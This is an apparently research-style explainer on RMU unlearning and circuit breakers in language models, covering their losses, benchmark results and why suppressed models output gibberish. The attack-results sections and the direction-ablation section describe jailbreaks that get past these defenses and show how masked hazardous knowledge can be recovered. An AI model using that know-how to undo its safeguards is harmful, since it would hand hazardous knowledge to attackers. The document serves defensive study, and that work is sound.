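Zou and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and measured the average success rate of six attacks. On Llama-3, adding harmful replies without requests lowered this rate from 5.8% to 2.5%, with little change in the MT-Bench score.

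Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the MT-Bench score. Both probably fell because the circuit breaker then acts on more prompts, including some harmless ones. It probably also replaces readable refusals with gibberish, which counts as an equally good defense in the attack tests.

They also compared the rerouting loss with three losses that use random vectors:

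| Loss on harmful text | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right angle to the original activation | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| RMU: one fixed random vector | did not converge | 2.8% |
| New random vector at each step, all entries positive | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| New random vector at each step, centered on zero | did not converge | – |

The two random-vector losses that draw a new vector at each step differ only in the signs of the vectors' entries. The loss with positive entries worked on Llama-3 because positive vectors point in similar directions, so redrawing them barely changes where training pushes the activations. This makes it close to RMU with a target that varies slightly. The loss with entries centered on zero failed because its vectors cancel each other out, as they did on Zephyr in *Beyond Forgetting*.

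RMU's failure on Llama-3 is weak evidence against RMU in general. Zou and colleagues say that its target length needs extensive tuning. The choice of layers may also explain the failure, if the comparison kept the loss at layers 10 and 20. Adaptive RMU worked on Llama-3-8B at layers 5 and 6 but had little effect from layer 10 to layer 13. On Mistral, the RMU loss converged and resisted attacks better than the rerouting loss, although it led to a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 compared with 7.5). The rerouting loss was therefore clearly better only on Llama-3. Its practical advantage is that developers don't have to choose a target length.

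### What happens inside the model

Zou and colleagues gave a Llama-3 model with circuit breakers the opening words of a harmful reply, as if it had already written them, and compared its activations with those of the original model. The activations hardly differed at layer 5. From layer 10 on, the cosine similarities changed sharply while the model was still processing the supplied words. Layer 10 is the first layer where the loss applies. The adapters could have changed earlier layers too, but the loss doesn't require it.

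The timing of the rerouting depends on the text. When the opening words given to Mistral included a disguised spelling of a drug's name, the rerouting began only after the model had started writing. Zou and colleagues describe this as common under attack. The model begins a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it outputs anything useful.

The norms of the activations also often grew much larger, although the rerouting loss does not depend on them. With one bomb-making prompt, the norms hardly grew at layer 10 but rose clearly at layer 20. In the Mistral example with the disguised word, the cosine similarities fell only slightly, while the norms in later layers rose sharply.

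Sondej and Yang's proposed explanation is that training can lower the cosine similarity either by removing the original activation or by leaving it in place and adding a large vector in another direction. If the original is again (4, 3), adding (−30, 40), which is at right angles to it and ten times as long, gives (−26, 43). The cosine similarity between this result and the original is only 0.10, so the rerouting loss has fallen by 90%, even though the sum still contains all of the original activation.

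Adding a large vector is probably also easier to learn, as it is in RMU, because the same vector works for nearly every token. If circuit breakers do learn to add one, they end up doing much the same thing as RMU, even though a large vector isn't their training target.

To fix this, Sondej and Yang replace cosine similarity with the dot product h · h′. In the example, adding (−30, 40) leaves the dot product at 25, so it doesn't reduce the loss, but turning the activation to (−3, 4) lowers the dot product to 0. Combined with a filter they developed to keep updates away from general knowledge, the dot-product loss damaged Llama-3.1-8B much less than the cosine loss for the same amount of unlearning. They also apply the loss directly to the MLPs' outputs before they are added to the residual stream, and report a 40% better trade-off between unlearning and damage.

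### The two designs compared

| | RMU | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Target on unwanted text | One fixed random vector of length c | Any vector at right angles to the original activation |
| Layers used in the loss | One, often layer 7 | Layers 10 and 20 |
| Weights that training changes | MLP weights in three layers | Adapters in layers 0 to 20 |
| Unwanted text | Biology papers and passages about hacking | Harmful requests and replies |
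| Retain text | Wikipedia | Conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and refusals |
| Intended trigger | Text about the subject | A harmful answer in progress |
| Aim | Remove knowledge of a subject | Stop a behavior |

The number of trained layers is not an essential difference between circuit breakers and RMU. For the model that accepts images, Zou and colleagues put adapters only in layers 14 to 16 and applied the loss at layer 16, which is very similar to RMU's arrangement.

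The more important difference between RMU and circuit breakers is their training data. The forget set that Li and colleagues built for RMU includes many harmless sentences because it samples a whole subject, while the circuit breaker set consists of harmful requests and replies. In principle, a model with circuit breakers can still discuss viruses in a biology lesson, if its activations there differ enough from the ones it has when giving instructions for misuse.

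### Is RMU really unlearning?

One of the WMDP paper's authors was unsure "whether RMU should still be classified as an unlearning method" and suggested that "circuit breaking" might be the better description. The comment appeared under Arditi's *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong arguing that much of RMU's effect comes from a large added vector that covers up knowledge still in the model.

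A reply in the same discussion instead grouped circuit breaking with unlearning, because both interfere with the capability itself. It compared refusal to a classifier in front of the model, and said a jailbreak can fool the classifier while the capability stays intact.

The WMDP author's suggestion fits how RMU works. RMU's loss doesn't refer to any fact or answer, and it can reach zero whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely can't use it. "Circuit breaking" therefore describes the training better than "unlearning", which is the result Li and colleagues hoped for. On this view, RMU is a circuit breaker triggered by a particular subject.

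To unlearn facts, Sondej and Yang developed their dot-product loss from circuit breakers, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tests it beside RMU as an unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang argue that losses on intermediate activations work better for this. The best of their losses on the final logits strongly prevented the model from recalling a dangerous answer, but the model could still recognize it among four options. Losses on intermediate activations prevented both. That looks more like forgetting, but a model with scrambled activations would also fail both tests, even if its weights still held the answer.

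## How well do they suppress the targeted content in standard tests?

In their developers' tests in 2024, RMU lowered three models' scores on WMDP to near the level of random guessing, and circuit breakers cut the average success rate of attacks by about 90%. Neither method lowered scores on general benchmarks by much. Other researchers have since reproduced the RMU result on Zephyr-7B, but RMU has worked less reliably on newer models.

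### RMU's original results

Li and colleagues used RMU to unlearn biology and cybersecurity together. These are the scores before and after:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

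Guessing gives 25%, so only the points above 25 reflect knowledge. On biology, Zephyr scored 38.7 points above guessing before unlearning and 6.2 after, or 16% of the original margin. Across the two subjects, the three models kept between 11% and 21% of their margin over guessing. On MMLU, they kept about 96% or more.

After unlearning, Zephyr still scores slightly above chance on WMDP. A model that guessed on the 1,273 biology questions would score within 2.4 points of 25% about 95% of the time, and Zephyr's 31.2% is well outside that range. Zephyr could still use some of its knowledge, or at least rule out some wrong options.

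The chemistry questions are a useful check because RMU's training didn't cover chemistry. Zephyr scored 45.8% on them both before and after RMU, while Mixtral lost 0.5 points and Yi-34B lost 3.2. So RMU didn't make the models fail at every technical question about weapons.

Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions, but their biology forget set includes papers that the question writers used as sources, so the biology test is close to the training text. The cybersecurity forget set came from a keyword search of GitHub and is less closely related to its test, but RMU did about as well on that test.

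Zephyr's accuracy fell on the 122 withheld biology questions as well as on the public ones. But with so few questions, an accuracy of about 31% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so RMU could be somewhat better or worse on the sensitive material. The withheld questions also came from the same writing project as the public ones.

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr. LLMU trains a model to give the forget texts lower probability and to produce random answers instead. SCRUB pushes the model's output probabilities on the forget set away from those of the original model. SSD weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

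| Method on Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |

LLMU, SCRUB and SSD all removed less of the target knowledge than RMU and did more damage elsewhere. After LLMU and SCRUB, the model could barely hold a conversation. But these were fairly weak methods to compare against. Researchers had developed SCRUB and SSD for image classifiers, and SCRUB was already known to do badly without most of the relevant training data, which is usually unavailable with WMDP. Li and colleagues tuned all three methods on Zephyr but didn't test them on larger models because they had done so poorly.

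In one small experiment, Li and colleagues tested the model's written answers. They took the automated attack that had made the original Yi-34B answer two dangerous questions and ran it on the RMU version for more than seven hours. The RMU version produced only gibberish. Two prompts are too few to establish a success rate, but the result shows that a model scoring 31% on a multiple-choice test may be unable to write a usable sentence on the subject.

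### Circuit breakers' original results

Zou and colleagues gave models harmful requests from HarmBench, first as plain requests and then under nine kinds of attack. The table shows a selection of attack success rates before and after they added circuit breakers:

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
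| Optimized text added to the request | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| Attacker supplies the reply's opening words | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| Attacker changes the input vectors | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
| Attacker changes the activations | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% → 3.8% | 76.7% → 9.8% |

Circuit breakers helped a great deal against attacks that supply the opening words of the reply. Refusal training is weak against these attacks because the model is already past the point where it would normally refuse. Circuit breakers are trained on harmful replies in progress, so this is the kind of attack they should handle best.

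The averages understate the risk to both models from a determined attacker, who can choose the attack that works best. The most successful text-only attack was rewriting the request, which worked 7.5% of the time on Llama-3 and 23.3% on Mistral. An attacker who tries several methods on the same request should succeed more often. The rates also apply mainly to harms like those in the training data, since when Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3 models on one category of harm each, each model resisted attacks best in its own category.

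General ability hardly changed. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral. On six knowledge and reasoning tests, Llama-3's average fell from 68.8 to 68.3 and Mistral's stayed at 65.4. The largest consistent loss was about two points on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

Zou and colleagues also tested R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against the optimized-text attack. It resisted that attack better than circuit breakers did (7.8% success compared with 11.2%), and also resisted translated requests better. It did worse on the other eight tests, often by a wide margin, and its average attack success rate was 31.7%. It scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, but that comparison is a little unfair because R2D2 had received less conversational training than the standard Mistral model.

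Zou and colleagues came closer to matching circuit breakers with a simpler method, a small classifier that monitors the original model's activations and stops the reply if they look harmful. Across five of the tests, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 6.8% of the time with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. On Mistral, the rates were 14.3% and 11.2%. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so its figures probably overstate how well it works. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from checking activations throughout the reply, which doesn't require changing the model.

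#### Images and agents

The image tests used a version of LLaVA-NeXT, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, and 133 harmful requests that each referred to a picture. Without an attack, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 77.4% to 2.3%. When an attacker with full access to the model altered the pictures, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. Using a written instruction to avoid harmful answers instead reduced compliance to 12.0% without an attack, but did not help against altered pictures, with which the model complied 96.2% of the time. With circuit breakers, altered pictures still succeeded for 22.9% of requests about illegal activity but for none about hate speech. Circuit breakers changed scores on two general image tests by half a point or less.

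To test agents, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama-3 complied with 58% of them without circuit breakers and 8% with them. When the researchers forced it to begin its reply with a function call, the rates rose to 82% and 14%. With circuit breakers, its score on a standard test of harmless function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

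#### Cygnet

Zou and colleagues' most heavily protected model was Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. No request succeeded in nine of the ten text tests. In the tenth, an attack that changes the input vectors, 7.9% of requests succeeded, making the average across all ten 0.8%. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama-3 on MT-Bench (8.21) and on the six knowledge and reasoning tests (71.9 on average).

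Zou and colleagues describe this as a reduction in harmful output of roughly two orders of magnitude. The averages give a reduction of about 48-fold, which is still large. But Cygnet combines several methods, so its results don't show how much circuit breakers contributed. The improvement in general ability presumably came from the rest of its training.

#### Longer conversations

Independent tests have found circuit breakers less reliable in multi-turn conversations, which Zou and colleagues did not claim to cover. In *D-Judge* (2026), five multi-turn attacks on the Llama-3 model with circuit breakers succeeded 17.0% of the time on average.

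### RMU in later comparisons

RMU is now a standard baseline for new unlearning methods, so many researchers have rerun it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* repeats the original experiment on Zephyr. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Zephyr and the much smaller Phi-1.5B. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma-2-2B and tests unlearning only on biology.

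| Model | Tested by | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* | 64.7 → 28.8 | 44.8 → 28.0 | 58.5 → 56.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | Fang and colleagues | 63.8 → 29.2 | 43.8 → 27.9 | 58.1 → 56.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | Wang and colleagues | 64.5 → 40.9 | 44.5 → 30.4 | 60.8 → 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fang and colleagues | 59.6 → 30.0 | 41.9 → 26.3 | 63.3 → 58.3 |
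| Qwen3-8B | Fang and colleagues | 74.2 → 36.5 | 45.1 → 34.4 | 73.0 → 60.0 |
| Phi-1.5B | Wang and colleagues | 53.3 → 45.7 | 33.4 → 31.7 | 43.9 → 41.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Khoriaty and colleagues | 58.6 → 31.5 | – | 57.1 → 58.3 |

Two of the three Zephyr reruns match or slightly improve on the 2024 results, but the third, by Wang and colleagues, is much worse. They say their MMLU score focuses on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where RMU does the most damage. This may explain part of the large drop in that score, but not why RMU removed so much less biology knowledge. They may also have used a different version of RMU, since they describe it as maximizing similarity to random vectors, whereas the original minimizes squared distance.

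The Gemma result is probably weaker than it looks, because the MMLU score covers only history, geography, human aging and computer science, none of which is close to virology.

RMU failed most clearly on Qwen3-8B, which lost 13 points on MMLU and still kept nearly half of its advantage over guessing on cybersecurity. Fang and colleagues blame differences in architecture, including an extra normalization step inside Qwen3's attention blocks and a larger number of layers. Their method, KUDA, brought the same model down to 28.4% on biology and 26.2% on cybersecurity, with MMLU at 68.9%. KUDA also moves activations, so that approach can work on Qwen3 even though RMU worked badly there. Like circuit breakers, KUDA lowers the cosine similarity between new and original activations. It also filters each weight update to remove the parts that would most affect retain text.

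The evidence conflicts for Llama-3.1-8B. Atil and colleagues found that RMU left their combined score unchanged at 0.29. The result Fang and colleagues report would score about 0.43 by the same formula. Since both groups used the same method and model, the difference most likely comes from their choice of settings. Researchers who use RMU as a baseline are presenting a rival method, so they have less reason to spend weeks tuning RMU than Li and colleagues did.

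RMU still compares well with methods that train on a model's output. On Zephyr, Fang and colleagues found that gradient ascent brought WMDP accuracy close to random guessing but cut MMLU to 33.0%. NPO, a gentler method that treats the forget texts as answers to avoid, left biology accuracy at 42.9% and MMLU at 45.7%. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a new loss to five existing methods and tests them on the cybersecurity questions. The best combination scored 0.674 on a measure of the balance between forgetting and general ability, compared with 0.677 for RMU's published 2024 result.

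The choice of retain set matters as much as it did in the original work. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, when harmless text from the same fields replaced Wikipedia, the model trained with RMU scored 48.5% on biology and 41.1% on cybersecurity, and its MMLU score still fell to 51.9%.

#### Books and news

RMU's results are also inconsistent on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. One part of MUSE tests whether a model can forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it learned from a fan-written encyclopedia about them. Fang and colleagues report that RMU nearly halved the model's score on questions about the books, from 58.8 to 30.9, while its score on the encyclopedia fell from 67.0 to 58.4. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, on the same benchmark, RMU scored only 14.9 on the knowledge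 the model should have kept, while two other methods scored above 46.

The news part of MUSE is harder because its forget and retain sets are random halves of one collection of BBC articles, with no difference in subject or style for RMU to detect. In tests by Fang and colleagues, RMU's score on the retained articles fell from 55.0 to 39.0.

#### Larger models

There is little recent evidence on large models. The largest models in the tests described here are still Yi-34B and Mixtral, which were tested in 2024. Wang and colleagues list RMU results for Yi-34B, but their cybersecurity and MMLU scores are identical to the 2024 ones, while their biology score is 51.2% and the original was 30.7%. This looks more like a copying error than a new measurement. Their table also seems to swap the biology and cybersecurity columns for Llama-3-8B.

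### What does a score near 25% mean?

A model can score near 25% on WMDP even if it has the knowledge being tested. For example, a model that always answers "A" would score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. An RMU model may score near 25% for a similar reason. If its later layers receive almost the same vector for every forget token, the logits for the four letters hardly depend on the question, and the model scores about 25% even if its weights still hold every fact.

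A low WMDP score can be misleading. In tests by Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent brought Zephyr's accuracy down to 24.7% on biology and 24.3% on cybersecurity, closer to guessing than RMU brought it in any of the Zephyr tests. But its accuracy on MMLU was also 24.3%, because the model had lost the ability to answer any multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that low WMDP accuracy alone is "insufficient evidence of selective forgetting".

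A good MMLU score rules out that kind of general breakdown, but it can't distinguish ignorance of a subject from disruption limited to that subject. MMLU and MT-Bench contain few questions on dangerous topics, so a model can produce nonsense on those topics and still do well on both. The MMLU score also averages 57 subjects, so it can hide large losses in a few of them, as it did for virology and computer security.

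Multiple-choice scores can also make suppression look weaker than it is, because a model may recognize the right answer among the options even if it could not write that answer itself. Gemma-2-2B, for example, still scored 31.5% on biology after RMU, but when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked it to make it write out an answer, it produced gibberish, as Yi-34B had.

A score near guessing has some practical value for a developer who serves a model through an interface, whichever explanation is right, because ordinary users can't get the answers by asking. How long that lasts depends on whether the model still contains knowledge that someone could recover, which multiple-choice tests can't measure.

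### What does a failed attack mean?

An attack success rate depends on who or what judges the replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The HarmBench judge matched the human labels well, which supports the figures for circuit breakers on text. But the six judges use different definitions of success, so rates from papers that use different judges aren't directly comparable. Even the circuit-breaker paper used different judges for text replies (the HarmBench classifier), image replies (people) and agents' actions (GPT-4 Turbo).

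The rate also doesn't show how many of the failed attacks produced a clear refusal and how many produced gibberish. Among Zou and colleagues' training variants, the Llama-3 model trained without refusals in its retain set had the best rate, but it probably wrote more gibberish than the standard version.

A reply that counts as a successful attack isn't necessarily useful to the attacker. The classifier checks whether the reply does what the request asked, but a reply can give the requested instructions and get them wrong. Some replies that count as failed attacks may still reveal harmful information. When a circuit breaker acts only after the model has begun a harmful answer, a yes-or-no label doesn't record how much of the answer the model had already given.

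## Why does the model write nonsense when it meets the removed content?

Arditi and Bilal Chughtai asked two versions of Zephyr-7B to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug. The original model named one. The RMU version wrote "The", a blank line, "The" again and then a long run of blank lines. When asked how a feature of ARM processors affects exploit writing, the RMU version began "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after" and soon went back to "The" and blank lines.

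Gemma-2-2B breaks down differently. The student duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, applied RMU to this model and asked it why the modern strains of one tuberculosis family are more virulent than the ancient ones. The model wrote a numbered list in which each line was grammatical, but the modern strains were more virulent, then less virulent, then more virulent again.

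With circuit breakers, the nonsense often starts only after the model has begun a harmful answer. When Zou and colleagues counted refusals, they looked for high perplexity as well as typical refusal phrases, presumably because nonsense doesn't contain those phrases.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of the text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

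perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and 100 if the model does as badly as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens each time. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) had the original Zephyr answer WMDP's biology questions and measured how well the RMU version predicted those answers. The RMU version's perplexity was about 2,300, roughly 1,600 times the original model's. Most words in such answers are ordinary English, so the RMU version has lost more than the facts. It gives very little probability to any readable text on this subject.

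In RMU, the model writes nonsense mainly because the trained layers add a large vector to the residual stream when the removed topic comes up. This vector leaves the later layers with little usable information about the question, and the training never covers what the model should write in that situation.

### The training never covers the reply

Ordinary language-model training compares the model's prediction with the real next token, so predicting gibberish raises the loss. The RMU and circuit-breaker losses don't depend on whether the model goes on to write a refusal, a wrong answer or blank lines.

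The lack of a target reply can't fully explain the nonsense, which also depends on how far the training pushes the activations and in what way. PINT, a method from Shkabrii and colleagues, doesn't specify a reply either. They used it to make a model forget that an invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When asked about the parents' jobs, the model replied in fluent English that the father was an actor and the mother a professor of literature. Its replies became less fluent only when the researchers made the forgetting much stronger.

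### Unfamiliar input for the later layers

RMU leaves Zephyr's layers from 8 upward unchanged. Those layers learned to process the activations that the original lower layers produced, but on the forbidden topics they now receive very different activations.

Arditi and Chughtai ran a few hazardous prompts through the original and RMU versions of Zephyr and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations began to differ sharply at the input to layer 8, where the RMU version's activation norms also jumped. The change should appear there, because the input to layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its loss. The jump in norms also fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that later layers do not process activations with very large norms well.

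A meaningful vector can also have this effect, since the truthfulness direction that Dang and colleagues tried in *Beyond Forgetting* lowered WMDP scores. Later layers can presumably use this direction at its normal strength, but probably not when it is much stronger than everything else in the activation.

### How a large vector drowns out the question

Because each block rescales its input, a long added vector shrinks everything else in the activation. Suppose two different questions produce activations of norm 5 that are at right angles to each other. RMU then adds the same vector to both, and this vector is at right angles to each of them. The table shows how similar the two activations become:

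| Norm of the added vector | Cosine similarity of the two activations | Distance between them after rescaling to norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

With an added vector of norm 50, the difference between the two questions shrinks to a tenth of its original size. The activations still contain the information that separates the questions, but the next block receives a much weaker version of it.

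The added vector can also activate neurons in later layers by itself. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, roughly speaking, becomes active if the sum is positive. Say the first question contributes 0.1 to this sum and the second contributes −0.1, so the neuron is active only for the first. If the added vector contributes 0.5, the sums become 0.6 and 0.4, and the neuron is active for both. When this happens to many neurons, the later layers process every question in much the same way.

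Shkabrii and colleagues describe an extreme case with two parents, a florist and a game developer. If RMU sent all the tokens about both parents to one point, the model would have to answer questions about their jobs the same way, perhaps by naming the same job for both or by giving no answer.

Real activations don't get that close. In the RMU version of Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.8 between tokens that follow a hazardous word. In the table, 0.8 corresponds to an added vector twice as long as the original activation. This comparison is rough because real activations are already somewhat alike before RMU, but it suggests that a good deal of information about the question reaches layer 8 in a weakened form.

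Dang and colleagues ran a related experiment in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They took the average activation h for the forget texts at one layer, added a fixed noise vector ξ, and measured how much this changed the output g of later layers:

noise sensitivity = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

In the RMU version of Zephyr, noise added at layer 7 had a minimal effect on layer 8. One would expect this if a large constant vector dominates the activation. Differences between questions are also small changes to that vector, so they should have little effect too.

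### Does the distortion persist?

Łucki and colleagues report that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations of all later tokens are distorted as well. Their example is a multiple-choice question about virulence factors, the traits that help a microbe cause disease. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens in the question.

At layer 7, the first 22 tokens had fairly distinct activations. The 23rd token was "vir", the start of "virulence". From that token on, the activations were nearly all alike, with similarities above 0.8. The original model showed no such jump in similarity.

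The distortion from "vir" can spread only to later tokens, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. RMU's training also favors distortion that persists, since the forget loss covers even the harmless words in a virology paper. The easiest way to lower that loss is probably to keep adding the vector once the topic is clear.

The distortion doesn't affect all later tokens equally. Some of the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, which mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, remained less similar to the others. The similarity also fell in higher layers, averaging about 0.3 at layers 20 and 31, where the tokens were still somewhat alike but clearly distinct.

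These measurements come from a single prompt. Arditi and Chughtai's results partly support them, because the activation norms in their prompts were still high at the last token. Łucki and colleagues also gave the model the beginning of a correct answer, at several lengths, but it still produced nonsense. A stretch of sensible text evidently doesn't remove the distortion, at least in this model.

### How errors build up

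Each bad token becomes part of the input for the next one. Łucki and colleagues saw this when they asked the RMU version of Zephyr how to protect oneself from bacteria. The answer began with normal advice about handwashing. A few lines later it recommended a "hand sananitizer", then mentioned "some parts of your journey", and then broke down into numbered fragments such as "(fixed) times".

The model seems to trigger its own distortion. A mildly hazardous word in the question leads to an answer with more such words, and each one adds more noise to the residual stream. Ordinary feedback probably contributes too, because the most likely continuation of a garbled sentence is often more garbled text. The bacteria example doesn't let us separate these two effects.

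The model can break down without either kind of feedback. The influenza answer went wrong almost immediately, before the model had written anything that could cause feedback. Feedback matters more for questions near the edge of the forbidden topic, where the distortion is weak at first and the opening sentences make sense.

Feedback may also explain why the text so often gets stuck in a loop. Elhage and colleagues described attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Once most of the question has faded, this copying could influence the output more than usual. That would fit the circular list from Gemma-2-2B, but it is a guess, since none of the RMU experiments tested it.

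### Do the logits still depend on the question?

Dang and colleagues tried to derive the nonsense mathematically. They assume that RMU has worked almost perfectly, so that the activation of every forget token at layer ℓ is the target plus a small random error ε:

activation = c·u + ε

Let g stand for everything the layers above ℓ do, and W for the table that turns the final vector into logits. Because ε is small, a straight-line approximation is good enough:

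logits = W g(c·u + ε) ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

J is the matrix that describes how the output of g changes when its input changes slightly. The first term, W g(c·u), is the same for every prompt on the forgotten subject. Only the second term varies, and it consists of small errors, so the prompt barely affects which token comes next. If the errors are normally distributed with variance η in each entry, the logits are normally distributed too, with mean W g(c·u) and covariance η W J Jᵀ Wᵀ.

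Dang and colleagues conclude that the logits become random and the model becomes less confident, and that this leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. To test this, they gave the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to the original Zephyr and to an RMU version. Each model wrote 30 tokens per question, always choosing the token with the highest logit, and they recorded that logit. These maximum logits were generally lower and varied less in the RMU version.

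#### What the derivation really predicts

The formula predicts repetition better than it predicts randomness. Suppose the model has only three possible tokens, "The", a line break and the name of a drug. The fixed term gives them logits of 6, 5 and 1, and the errors change each logit by at most 0.3. "The" then has the highest logit at every step, whatever the question was. This resembles the influenza answer, with its "The" and its blank lines. The word salad about ARM processors is more varied, and to produce it the errors would have to be large enough to keep changing which token has the highest logit.

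Within any one model, c·u is a constant, so it has no variance. This weakens Dang and colleagues' argument that a larger c should make the logits more random because the variance of c·u is c² times the variance of u. Their calculation would apply to a collection of models trained with different draws of u, and even those draws are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The narrower spread of maximum logits in their data also fits a nearly constant output better than a random one.

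A lower maximum logit is also weak evidence of low confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 4 and 4, for example, give the same probabilities as 6, 0 and 0. And because the model in this test always chose the top token, its confidence had no effect on what it wrote. It could have given every token a low probability and still produced sensible text, as long as a sensible token came first each time. The drop in confidence therefore doesn't explain the nonsense, where the wrong token comes first, or the repetition, where the same token keeps coming first. The fixed term in the formula helps explain both.

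#### Where the assumption fails

The assumption that every forget token reaches c·u is a simplification. The tokens before "vir" in Łucki and colleagues' example were not distorted, and attention blocks in the later layers can still use them. By the top of the network, the distorted tokens had become distinct from each other again, which the formula doesn't allow for. Gemma's list about tuberculosis reuses words from the question, so the prompt clearly still affected the logits in that model.

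RMU can also fail to reach its target at all. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes several failed attempts to apply it to the much older and smaller GPT-2. There, the first token of any text has an activation norm of about 3,000, compared with about 87 for the other tokens, and many attention heads focus on it by default. RMU's loss uses the squared distance between each token's activation and a target vector. If the target vector has a small norm, the first token contributes about 9 million to the loss and each of the others about 7,600, so in a 50-token text the first token accounts for about 96% of the loss.

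Almost all of the training therefore went into moving that one token. The model still answered every question about the forget set correctly, but its perplexity rose, meaning it became worse at predicting text. Damaged text alone is therefore not a sign that the knowledge has gone. Leaving the first token out of the loss fixed that problem, but the model still got 99% of the answers right because the forget and retain prompts shared too much wording. RMU eventually worked on a newer model, Qwen3, when the loss covered only the last token of the prompt and the answer.

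Dang and colleagues' derivation is most useful as a description of an extreme case. The closer the activations get to c·u, the less the output should depend on the question and the more uniform it should be. This may also explain why Li and colleagues' attack on the RMU version of Yi-34B failed. Such attacks change the prompt gradually and need some sign of which changes help, which they hardly get if the logits barely respond to the prompt.

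### What happens when the vector is removed?

The measurements above show that large activations and nonsense occur together. Arditi and Chughtai tested whether the activations cause the nonsense. If the added vector is the cause, a model that can't add it should write normally again.

Researchers had the weights of both the original Zephyr and the RMU version, so they compared the two models' activations to estimate the direction of the added vector. They found one junk direction for biology and another for cybersecurity. They then prevented the RMU model from using either direction, without further training.

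The model's replies became mostly coherent. It wrote a fluent explanation of the ARM feature instead of the word salad. On the influenza question, it wrongly answered in a normal sentence that no such mutation was known, though the original model had named one. The activation norms fell back to about their original level, and the activations regained most of their similarity to the original model's.

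Accuracy on WMDP also rose. The model regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity, so the vector had been masking some knowledge that the model could still use. Łucki and colleagues report biology accuracy of 54.2% after this change, compared with 29.9% for the RMU version and 64.4% for the original model.

This is the best evidence that the added vector causes the nonsense. It's stronger than any comparison of norms or logits, because Arditi and Chughtai changed the suspected cause and the effect largely went away. But they describe the project as a few days' exploration of one pair of models. They show sample answers that are coherent again, but don't report how often this happens. They also don't report the effect of removing a random direction, which would test whether almost any change of this size disturbs RMU.

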